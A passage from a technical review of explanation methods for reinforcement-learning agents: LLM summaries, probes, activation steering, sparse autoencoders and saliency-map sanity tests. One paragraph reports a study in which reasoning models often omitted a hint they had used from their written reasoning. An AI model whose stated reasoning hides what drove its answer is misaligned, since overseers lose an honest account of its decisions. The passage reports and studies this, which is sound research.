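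Gajcin and Dusparic, who have surveyed counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning, argue that a useful counterfactual should be reachable as well as similar to the current scene. A scene is reachable if the agent could get there in a few actions. In Pac-Man, a screen that still shows a pellet Pac-Man has already eaten differs from the current one by only a few pixels, but no sequence of moves can reach it. A screen with Pac-Man a short distance to the left may differ by more pixels but take only two moves to reach. Gajcin and Dusparic's method searches sequences of the agent's possible actions for scenes that are easy to reach and likely to lead to the desired action.

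Reachability is most useful to people who can act on the explanation, such as an operator who wants to know how to get a different decision, and less useful to someone looking for hidden faults. The scene that separates agents A and B cannot be reached while the opponent follows the ball, but it matters as soon as a different opponent plays.

### Turning recorded play into text

Clips leave viewers to work out the pattern for themselves. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, have a language model do this. Their agents act in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The method has three steps:

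1. The agent plays 50 games.
2. A program with fixed rules turns each observation and action into a sentence, such as where the key is and that the agent turned left.
3. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reads these descriptions together with an account of the task and writes a summary.

Admoni and colleagues generate ten summaries for each agent and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They choose the summary fifth closest to the average, because the closest ones tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

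The summaries described some real patterns. For an efficient agent in the door task, the model wrote that games took 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25. It wrote that an agent that could see only a few squares moved forward until it met an obstacle and then turned. It correctly described the behaviour of an agent that picked its actions at random as unstructured.

Six graduate students who do research in reinforcement learning then watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. On average, the model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the model's, with partial matches counted as half. Because the students saw so little video, they may have marked down some correct claims that the model based on 50 games. All the students rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls", and a record of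 moves can't show whether an agent checks for anything.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% said written summaries were better than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when asked which of three videos matched a summary, people given text did not do significantly better than people given clips on any of the three questions. People often prefer an explanation without learning more from it.

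Some participants valued the text because it explained why the agent made odd turns. The language model could only guess at the reasons, since it received descriptions of the agent's situations, actions and rewards but no information from inside the network. Given recordings of paddle agent B, a language model would probably report that the agent follows the ball, because that is how people play Pong. In a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, language models struggled to work out an agent's policy from records of its play (cited in Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*).

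### Giving the language model evidence from the agent

Belouadah and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, instead give the language model a feature attribution for each decision. They calculate it with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input. For paddle agent A, with the ball at 0.8 and a baseline of 0.5, the ball's attribution would be 0.3. The language model also receives the state, the action, and notes on how the environment works and which errors to avoid, and then explains why the agent took the action.

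The study tested agents that balance a pole on a cart or land a spacecraft, using 15 states from each task. Reviewers gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points for soundness, meaning that it correctly describes the action's effects and connects them to the goal. They gave up to 2 more points for what the study calls fidelity, meaning that the explanation mentions the inputs with the highest attribution scores. This differs from the fidelity of a surrogate policy.

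The study compared a single attempt with repeated rounds of criticism and revision, and with extra training on 500 good explanations per task. The average soundness scores for the spacecraft were:

| Language model | Single attempt | Criticism and revision | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
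| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The smaller models often got the physics wrong, for instance by writing that an engine corrects a tilt when it makes the tilt worse. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such errors.

The scoring could penalise a true explanation of a badly trained agent, and better models would not solve this. An explanation gets 0 for soundness if it contradicts the agent's goal, as in the study's own example, "pushes left to move away from the pad". A badly trained agent might do exactly that, in which case the true explanation would score 0 while an invented good reason could score 2. The revision instructions also forbid criticising the action itself. The benchmark therefore tests whether a language model can give a sensible justification, which is useful for a competent agent but could hide the faults of a poor one.

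The fidelity score has a similar weakness. The attribution is part of the language model's instructions, so a model can score well by repeating the highest-ranked inputs. If the attribution is wrong about the agent, for example because of its baseline, the text will repeat the error in fluent prose. Belouadah and colleagues also describe a method in which a language model explains the relevant part of a decision tree fitted to the agent, and that text can likewise be no more faithful to the agent than the tree is.

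Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the spacecraft explanations and took the majority verdict. It matched the human soundness score in 76% of cases but identified only 66% of the unsound explanations. The models tended to give full marks to fluent explanations that were only partly correct. When the researchers planted errors in good explanations, the models identified 80% of the unsound ones.

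### When the agent states its own reasons

Some agents are language models that write out their reasoning before they act. This text becomes part of the input from which the agent produces its next words, so it can influence the action. By contrast, a commentary by another model, such as a SySLLM summary, can be deleted without changing the agent it describes.

Written reasoning that affects a model's answer can be plausible and still leave out something else that changed the answer. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, showed this in 2025 by giving language models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. When a model had evidently used the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The percentages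 may not hold for today's agents, because both models are from early 2025 and answering one question is much simpler than working through a long task.

HighwayLLM pairs a trained driving agent with a language model that predicts the car's next positions and gives reasons for its predictions. Those reasons cover only the language model's part of the decision, so a passenger who reads them still doesn't know why the driving agent chose to change lanes.

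## What can be read from the activity inside an agent's network?

Written reasons can leave out what decided an action. Researchers who have the agent's network can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to action. DQN computes thousands of activations for every screen, and a single one usually means as little on its own as a single weight. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many activations, and must then test whether the agent's choices depend on them.

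### Maps of hidden states

Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, mapped what DQN had learned in Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man. They let each trained agent play and recorded the 512 activations in the network's last hidden layer for 120,000 game states. They then used t-SNE to plot each state as a dot on a plane, with states that had similar activations close together. They coloured the dots by facts about the game, such as the position of the ball or the amount of oxygen left, and examined the game screens in each cluster.

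In Breakout, three clusters contained the screens in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall. Once the agent entered these clusters, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. Another cluster came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network groups states by how the game will go on, and not only by how they look. That is plausible for a network trained to predict future reward, but the screens also share an important visual feature, since the ball is above the bricks in both cases.

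The maps also revealed faults. In Seaquest, the player earns a large bonus for surfacing with six rescued divers. The map separated states with a diver on board from states without one, but the predicted value did not rise when the agent picked up a diver, and the agent never collected more than two. The first states of a game, in which zeros stand in for the missing earlier frames, lay in isolated regions of the maps and had wrong values. Zahavy and colleagues suggested using copies of the first frame instead of zeros.

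Zahavy and colleagues then automated part of the analysis. Their program sorts the states into 15 to 25 clusters and estimates how often the agent moves from one to another. They used 100 games to learn which moves between clusters are typical of high-scoring and low-scoring games, then flagged any of 60 new games that began to resemble the low-scoring ones. The unflagged games scored higher on average than the full 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pac-Man. The program can therefore identify some low-scoring games while they are still being played. The researchers envisaged a human operator taking over at that point, but the experiment doesn't show whether an operator would do better.

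A map of the network's activations can't show which differences between them affect the agent's actions. DQN's Q-values are weighted sums of the last layer's activations, one sum for each action. With 18 actions and 512 activations, the activations can change in many ways that leave all 18 sums the same. In Seaquest, the map's clusters could be separated by oxygen level even if oxygen level had no effect on what the agent does.

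For agents with a memory layer, *DRLViz* (2019) displays the memory as a heat map in which each column is a moment in the game. Analysts can filter the map, for instance to moments when an item was in view, and examine which parts of the memory were active when the agent made a mistake. Experts tried the tool on agents that collect items in a simulator based on the shooting game Doom. As with the t-SNE maps, a person has to notice a pattern and guess what it means.

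### Linear probes

A linear probe replaces the guess with a measurement. Researchers choose a concept, such as "a ghost is near", and label many recorded states with the correct answer. They then train a very simple predictor to give the answer from the agent's activations. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a logit

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights for that answer. The answer with the largest logit is the probe's prediction. The agent's own weights stay fixed throughout. The probe is simple on purpose, because a powerful predictor could work out the concept by itself from activations that hardly represent it.

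An early study of this kind, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2021), examined a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Simple predictors could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the activity in AlphaZero's network, although the program had never seen a human game and was never rewarded for playing like a human. Many of these concepts became predictable around the point in training when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was developing rapidly.

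A probe may succeed because the information it predicts is already easy to read from the input. For example, a probe may correctly predict which side has more pieces on a chessboard even if the network has not computed this. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input and compare the two probes' accuracy.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, journal version 2025), Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts that people had not already named. They searched for directions in AlphaZero's activations, using complex positions they picked out with the help of its training history. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to another program and it seemed new compared with human games. Since the concepts had no names, they turned each one into a set of chess puzzles.

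Four of the world's top grandmasters studied these puzzles along with some of the lines AlphaZero had considered, and got better at solving similar puzzles. This suggests that people can use an agent's activations to learn from it as well as to check it for faults. But four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. A grandmaster's success with a concept also does not prove that the concept guides AlphaZero's own play.

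### Is the information used?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives several reasons why an accurate probe is weak evidence about an agent's decisions. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, or later layers may not use the information.

The paddle agents show both problems. Suppose a network version of agent A internally computes b − p and o, the height of the opponent's paddle, but uses only b − p for its score. A probe can read o perfectly from the network's activity, although o has no effect on the agent's moves.

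To test whether an agent uses an activation, researchers change it while the network is running and see whether the action changes. They may set it to zero, replace it with its value from another game, or push it in a chosen direction (steering). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes probes as evidence of association and these changes as evidence from intervention. In the network version of agent A, changing o inside the network has no effect, while changing b − p from 0.3 to −0.3 makes the paddle go down instead of up.

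Even this doesn't establish what an activation represents. A network version of agent B would compute o − p, which equals b − p in every training scene. A probe for "how far the ball is above the agent's paddle" would therefore be perfect on those scenes, and setting the activation to −0.3 would again make the paddle go down. A researcher could do both tests correctly and still conclude that agent B follows the ball. The intervention shows that the agent uses the activation, but the researcher also has to change the game to find out which height it tracks.

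### Finding objects and making an agent blind to them

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent that plays CoinRun from the screen. In this game, a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates each level at random, and the trained agent failed about one in 200.

The researchers focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. A channel is the map that one filter produces, with an activation for each position on the screen. They used integrated gradients to score how much each activation contributed to the predicted value, and combined the channels into a few features. To label a feature, they looked at the parts of recorded screens that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left.

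The features helped explain errors in the value function. At one point the predicted chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background had activated the coin feature. At another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network responded to the crouching character as if it were a buzzsaw. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's play, so they could not have been found by studying its moves alone.

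To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights of the next layer so that it no longer received a particular feature. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and counted what it collided with:

| Levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
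| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly had the effects the labels predicted. The rise for enemies moving right may come from enemies that turned around. The last row shows that the explanation was incomplete, since an agent without the buzzsaw feature still avoided far more buzzsaws than one that couldn't see them at all. The network must have had another way of detecting them.

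How well the method works also depends on how varied the agent's training was. Two of the researchers independently judged about 20% of the features to be interpretable, on average, in agents trained on only 100 fixed levels, compared with 84% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. The agents trained on 100 levels also completed less than two thirds of new levels. Hilton and colleagues suggest that a network has to learn general features, such as "buzzsaw", only if its training is too varied for it to rely on memory. They call the comparison mainly illustrative, because the judgements were subjective and the judges could sometimes guess which kind of agent they were looking at. If the idea is right, agents trained on unvarying Atari games will be hard to explain with this method.

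The study is not purely post-hoc, because Hilton and colleagues designed the network to be easier to interpret, for instance by using five convolutional layers where the standard design had 12. Someone given a finished agent can't make such design choices.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

An agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where, during training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner anyway. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the part of the agent's network that represents the cheese. They examined a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations. By looking at these activations for mazes with the cheese in different places, they found 11 channels whose activity moved with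 the cheese.

They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze, at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent's most likely move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent largely through the position of the cheese, but the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

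The researchers could steer the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent then often walked towards the matching part of the maze. With the cheese removed, they calculated the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square. It was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. An agent that takes each step with a probability of 0.695 has only a 2.6% chance of completing a ten-step path without a detour.

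Putting real cheese on the square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues also steered the agent without choosing channels by hand. They combined activations recorded from different runs of the network into a single set of changes, which they added or subtracted while the agent was playing.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level impossible. DRC agents learn the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a model of how it works or a procedure for searching ahead. But they solve more levels when they get a few extra steps to compute before their first move, which made researchers suspect that they plan.

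In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in the network's activity. Each of DRC's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained probes on these numbers to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe has only 160 weights, but the probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time.

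To test whether the agent follows these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to favour the long route. The edit used the probe's own weights:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding the weights for "never" to squares on the short route and the weights for a direction to the start of the long route should make the agent take the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of levels for the agent's own path, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the path of a box. Random vectors of similar size worked in at most 34% of levels, probably because a large enough disturbance can divert the agent from the short route by chance.

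Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on difficult standard levels. They made the smallest change to the activations h that raises the probe's logit to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Here p is the probe's list of weights. For example, if the activations are h = (1, 2), the weights are p = (1, 1) and α = 10, the logit is 3, and the edit adds 3.5 to each activation to raise the logit to 10. The table compares how well each probe predicted the game with how often such an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score, at most 100, accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

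| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box predicted well, but editing the activations along its weights hardly affected the agent, as we would expect if the information were present but not used. However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. The researchers changed the activations for one square at a time, while those for the rest of the board still encoded the old plan. Some edits were also meant to cause pushes that would have ruined the level. When the researchers counted an edit of the box direction as successful if any of the three other directions worked, the success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5%. Differences in levels and edits may also explain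 why Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's own path much more reliably.

The probes helped to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan read by the box probe was worse than usual when a circle began and improved faster while the agent was walking. Giving the agent six extra steps to compute before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles, so the agent was evidently using most of these circles to gain time to compute.

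It was less clear whether the agent searches, in the sense of comparing several plans and picking the best. Bush and colleagues thought its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The 2024 study found no sign that the agent attaches a value to each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search in this sense.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later examined all 96 channels by hand in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that 59 hold the planned paths directly, for example with high activity on the squares where a box will move right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for boxes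 and the agent changed the agent's move as intended in 88.1% of cases. They argue that the earlier probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Because the channels had clear meanings, the researchers could read part of the algorithm from the weights between them. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls produce negative activity that travels back along the path and erases it. Where two paths compete, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. This is stronger evidence of search than the 2024 study provided, although a path's strength differs from an ordinary value because it doesn't depend on the path's length. The researchers also tested their account by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. The agent, trained on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a 40-by-40 board.

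### Features that nobody chose in advance

A probe can find only what researchers choose to look for. Much of the work in 2026 instead uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features without anyone specifying in advance what the features should mean. One network turns the activations into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and another approximately reconstructs the original activations from that list. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applied the method to robots that follow written instructions, using recordings of 500 attempts at tasks. It used 2,048 features, with at most 64 active at once, and looked for those associated with success or failure.

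People still have to work out what the features mean. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of agents that sort shapes into buckets according to hidden rules, compares each feature with concepts such as the chosen bucket. If a feature is active in 50 decisions and the agent chooses the top-left bucket in 45 of them, the feature's precision for that concept is 0.9. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) matches features to events in a robot's recorded behaviour, and warns against assuming that the robot's network contains cleanly separated concepts.

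As with a probe, a match of this kind is only a correlation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) therefore describes a further test, which holds a feature at a high value while the robot's network runs. Developers often train such robots with imitation learning from human demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, but the method works on activations and needs no reward.

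All this requires complete access to the network and a great deal of work. The Sokoban network has only about 1.3 million weights, and the game has simple rules and a board that matches the layout of the activations. Even so, after several studies, Taufeeque and colleagues could not say what 21 of the network's 96 channels do.

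## How can an explanation be checked against the agent?

Researchers can change an activation inside a network and see whether the agent acts differently. Heat maps, surrogate policies and written accounts need similar checks, because people tend to judge them by whether they look sensible, which only compares the explanation with their expectations.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes the problem for image classifiers, whose saliency maps researchers had often scored by how well they picked out the object in the picture. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a correct map highlights the road and gets a poor score. Similarly, a map that wrongly highlights the ball for paddle agent B would look better to most people than a correct one.

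A map can look convincing even without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps of an image classifier closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks the outlines in a picture.

### What researchers claimed from saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of the papers, that relied on saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All the claims concerned Atari games.

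All 46 claims treated bright areas as a sign of what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation, for example that a racing agent recognised dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and got ready for the next race. Only three, or 7%, came with further experimental evidence:

- Researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes. They placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent went past without eating it.
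- A Space Invaders agent usually shot from the far left. When the researchers turned the aliens' triangular formation upside down, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them.
- A Seaquest agent seemed not to understand its oxygen meter. The researchers watched more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong. A narrower claim, such as that the agent fires at divers as often as at enemies, would be easy to check.

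They recommend writing every claim in the same form:

{objects or features} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For the Breakout tunnel, the claim is that the bricks' salience means the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves its paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel. Stated this way, the claim implies that if someone moves the tunnel, the bright area of the saliency map should move with it.

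### Changing the game itself

Blurring the ball changes the image, but the ball is still there in the game. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion, and they preferred to change the game itself and render a new screen from it. Such a change should preserve the concept being tested. For example, a tunnel through the wall in Breakout is still a tunnel when the wall is mirrored. Moving the player may change several relevant things at once, making it impossible to tell which of them mattered.

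One study used ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. The researchers trained agents with A2C, an actor-critic method, on Breakout and on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man where the player must walk along every passage while avoiding enemies. For each altered scene, they computed saliency maps using gradients, blurring and object masking.

In Breakout, the tunnel was bright on the map of the original scene. It became less bright when they shifted the wall to the left and brighter when they shifted it to the right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern. They conclude that the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's location. This refutes the general claim that the map shows an agent aiming at tunnels. However, the experiment measured the maps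 and not the agent's shots, so the agent might still have aimed at tunnels where it usually dug them.

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. One possible reason was that the agent used the score to tell how far it had got along a memorised route. The researchers tried four changes to the display:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- showing a new random number every 5 to 20 steps
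- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early, but the score's brightness over time stayed close to the original. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

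Atrey and colleagues write that all but one of these correlations were statistically insignificant, but three of the four p-values they report are below 0.001. They seem to have treated 1,000 consecutive steps as independent measurements, which exaggerates the significance because neighbouring steps are so alike. The size of the correlations is a better guide, and it supports their conclusion that the maps reveal little about how the agent uses the score. The maps did correctly indicate that the score mattered to the agent, which played worse when the display was wrong.

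The third study concerned the enemies in Amidar, which seemed brighter on the maps when they were close to the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies in order to avoid them. The researchers measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer and further away. On the blur maps, closer enemies were somewhat brighter in ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship nearly disappeared, apart from a weak correlation of −0.13 for one of them. They report no correlation in either case, which is not quite right for the blur maps, but distance itself probably wasn't what made enemies bright.

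Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be used to form hypotheses about an agent but not to confirm them. Their evidence comes from two games, one training method and one kind of network without memory. They chose the three hypotheses partly because the behaviour was unusual or interesting, so we can't infer from three failures how often such claims fail. The tunnel result might well be different for another kind of agent, since Beylier and colleagues found that in Breakout the bricks received about three times as much relevance in DQN agents as in A2C agents.

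Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raise two further objections to checking claims one by one. It takes a lot of human work, and a failed claim doesn't show whether the saliency map was wrong or the person misread it. The second objection matters to someone choosing between methods, but a person who relied on the claim would be misled in either case.

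### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned must depend on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this dependence by replacing the trained weights with random ones, one layer after another from the output layer down, and recomputing the map after each replacement. If the map hardly changes, it can't help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

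"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps of image classifiers before and after randomizing the networks' weights. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

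Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In one example, a bird's outline was still visible after the researchers randomized several parts of the network, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original. Someone looking at the map could easily miss that the network was mostly random. The outline can remain because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and a baseline. If the background and baseline are both black, every background pixel scores 0 whatever the weights are.

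In a second test, they trained a classifier on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a normally trained classifier, as they should, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. This test doesn't transfer directly to reinforcement learning, because agents have no labels to shuffle.

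The results also depend on the pictures used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, since its maps highlighted the right object and looked different for a random network. A method's failure on pictures of a single object may therefore be due as much to the pictures as to the method.

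Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that reversed every gradient map, making the least important pixels the brightest, would pass because its maps would change with the weights just as much as the originals.

### Deletion and insertion

Other tests check whether the pixels that a map ranks highest affect the output. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two. The deletion test hides pixels step by step, starting with those ranked most important, and plots the output. If the map is good, the output drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with the whole image hidden and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map gives a large area under the curve.

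Paddle agent A can illustrate both. The ball and the opponent's paddle are at 0.8, and the agent's own paddle is at 0.5. Hiding an input means setting it to 0.5. One map ranks the ball first, and another wrongly ranks the opponent's paddle first.

| Ranking | Score during deletion | Area | Score during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, opponent, own paddle | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.25 |
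| Opponent, ball, own paddle | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0, 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.15 |

The correct map scores best on both tests. But a map that ranked the ball first and the agent's own paddle second would get the same areas the table gives for the correct map. That paddle is already at 0.5, so neither test can detect whether a map ranks it correctly.

What replaces the hidden pixels matters here too. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval patch of a picture to a plain grey background may make a classifier label it "balloon", so they started the insertion test from a blurred picture. For the deletion test they replaced pixels with a plain colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

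According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), the insertion test favours maps that spread importance widely, while the deletion test favours sharply focused ones. The paper treats deletion as the better test because it starts from the real picture, whereas insertion starts from an artificial one. The paper's own method also does best on deletion. Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because deletion works too much like the methods they were testing, which also hide parts of the screen.

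*XRL-Bench* uses related tests for agents. Two of its measures mask the important or the unimportant inputs and check the accuracy of the agent's decisions, and two others measure how much the agent's output changes. A fifth measures stability, the largest change in the explanation relative to a small change in the input. Stability alone is little evidence that an explanation is right, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable.

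With an agent, researchers can also measure the effect on reward. Cheng and colleagues describe this test for explanations that pick out critical steps in a game. If the steps are really critical, interfering with them should reduce the agent's reward more than interfering with the same number of other steps. In the studies they review, disturbing 10% of the steps could greatly reduce an agent's reward, and attacks did more damage when guided by explanations with higher fidelity scores. Some researchers have instead resumed training from the critical steps and compared how much the agent improved. This test is less direct because the improvement also depends on the retraining method, which can overfit to those steps.

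### How saliency methods did on Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both the scrambling test and the insertion test to DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, with 1,000 screens from each game. They compared five methods that alter the input:

- occlusion, which covers one small square at a time
- the blur score of Greydanus and colleagues
- SARFA
- RISE, which hides many random areas at once and averages the results
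- LIME, which here hides groups of similar neighbouring pixels

Most of the maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. The main exception was the blur score, which changed little when they scrambled only the output layer, even though that layer turns the network's activity into Q-values and so has a large influence on the agent's choice. Replacing the blur with black circles didn't make the maps more sensitive to the scrambling. They became much more sensitive when the researchers measured the change in the chosen action alone, instead of adding up the changes over all actions. LIME maps also stayed similar after scrambling on one of the three measures used, probably because the edges between LIME's groups of pixels stay in the same place.

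For the insertion test, the researchers tracked two numbers, because a Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. Suppose the actions have Q-values of 50, 49, 48 and 47, and restoring part of the screen raises all four by 10. The agent now expects more points, but its preferences among the actions are unchanged. The researchers used the chosen action's Q-value, divided by its value on the full screen, to represent the state value. They used the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the average over all actions, to represent the choice of action. In the example, the chosen action's advantage is 1.5 before and after the change.

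They also hid pixels in two ways, with black and with random noise. These are the average areas under the curve for two of the games with black, where higher is better:

| Map | Ms. Pac-Man: state value | Ms. Pac-Man: action choice | Breakout: state value | Breakout: action choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (black squares) | 3.08 | 1.23 | 3.16 | 0.02 |
| Blur score | 0.66 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 0.19 |
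| SARFA (black circles) | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 3.39 | 0.29 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 6.12 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 2.13 | 0.07 |

For action choice, SARFA did best in every game except Breakout. For state value, occlusion did best in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, while versions of LIME did best in Breakout and Space Invaders. The results varied a lot from screen to screen, especially in Breakout, so small differences between methods mean little.

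An example from Ms. Pac-Man shows why the two questions need different maps. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined marked the displayed score, while maps from every other method often did. The score is a good predictor of how many points an agent can still expect, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

The way a map is made had a surprisingly large effect. For state value in Ms. Pac-Man, changing the colour of the covering squares from black to grey reversed the results:

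| | Test hides pixels with black | Test hides pixels with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map made with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion map made with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each version did worse than a random map on one of the tests. With noise, random maps beat all the original methods on action choice in Frostbite and Space Invaders, though grey squares, or SARFA with a blur, then did better than random.

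Huber and colleagues sensibly conclude that each map shows something narrower than what mattered for the decision. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering part of the screen with a black square in effect removes the objects there, because the background is black, so the map shows which objects' presence mattered. The researchers advise others to decide what they want to know and then search systematically for suitable settings, since adjusting a map until it looks reasonable may make it more convincing without making it more accurate. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings themselves, but chose among them with the same kind of insertion test that they used for the final comparison, so the scores probably make all the methods look better than they are.

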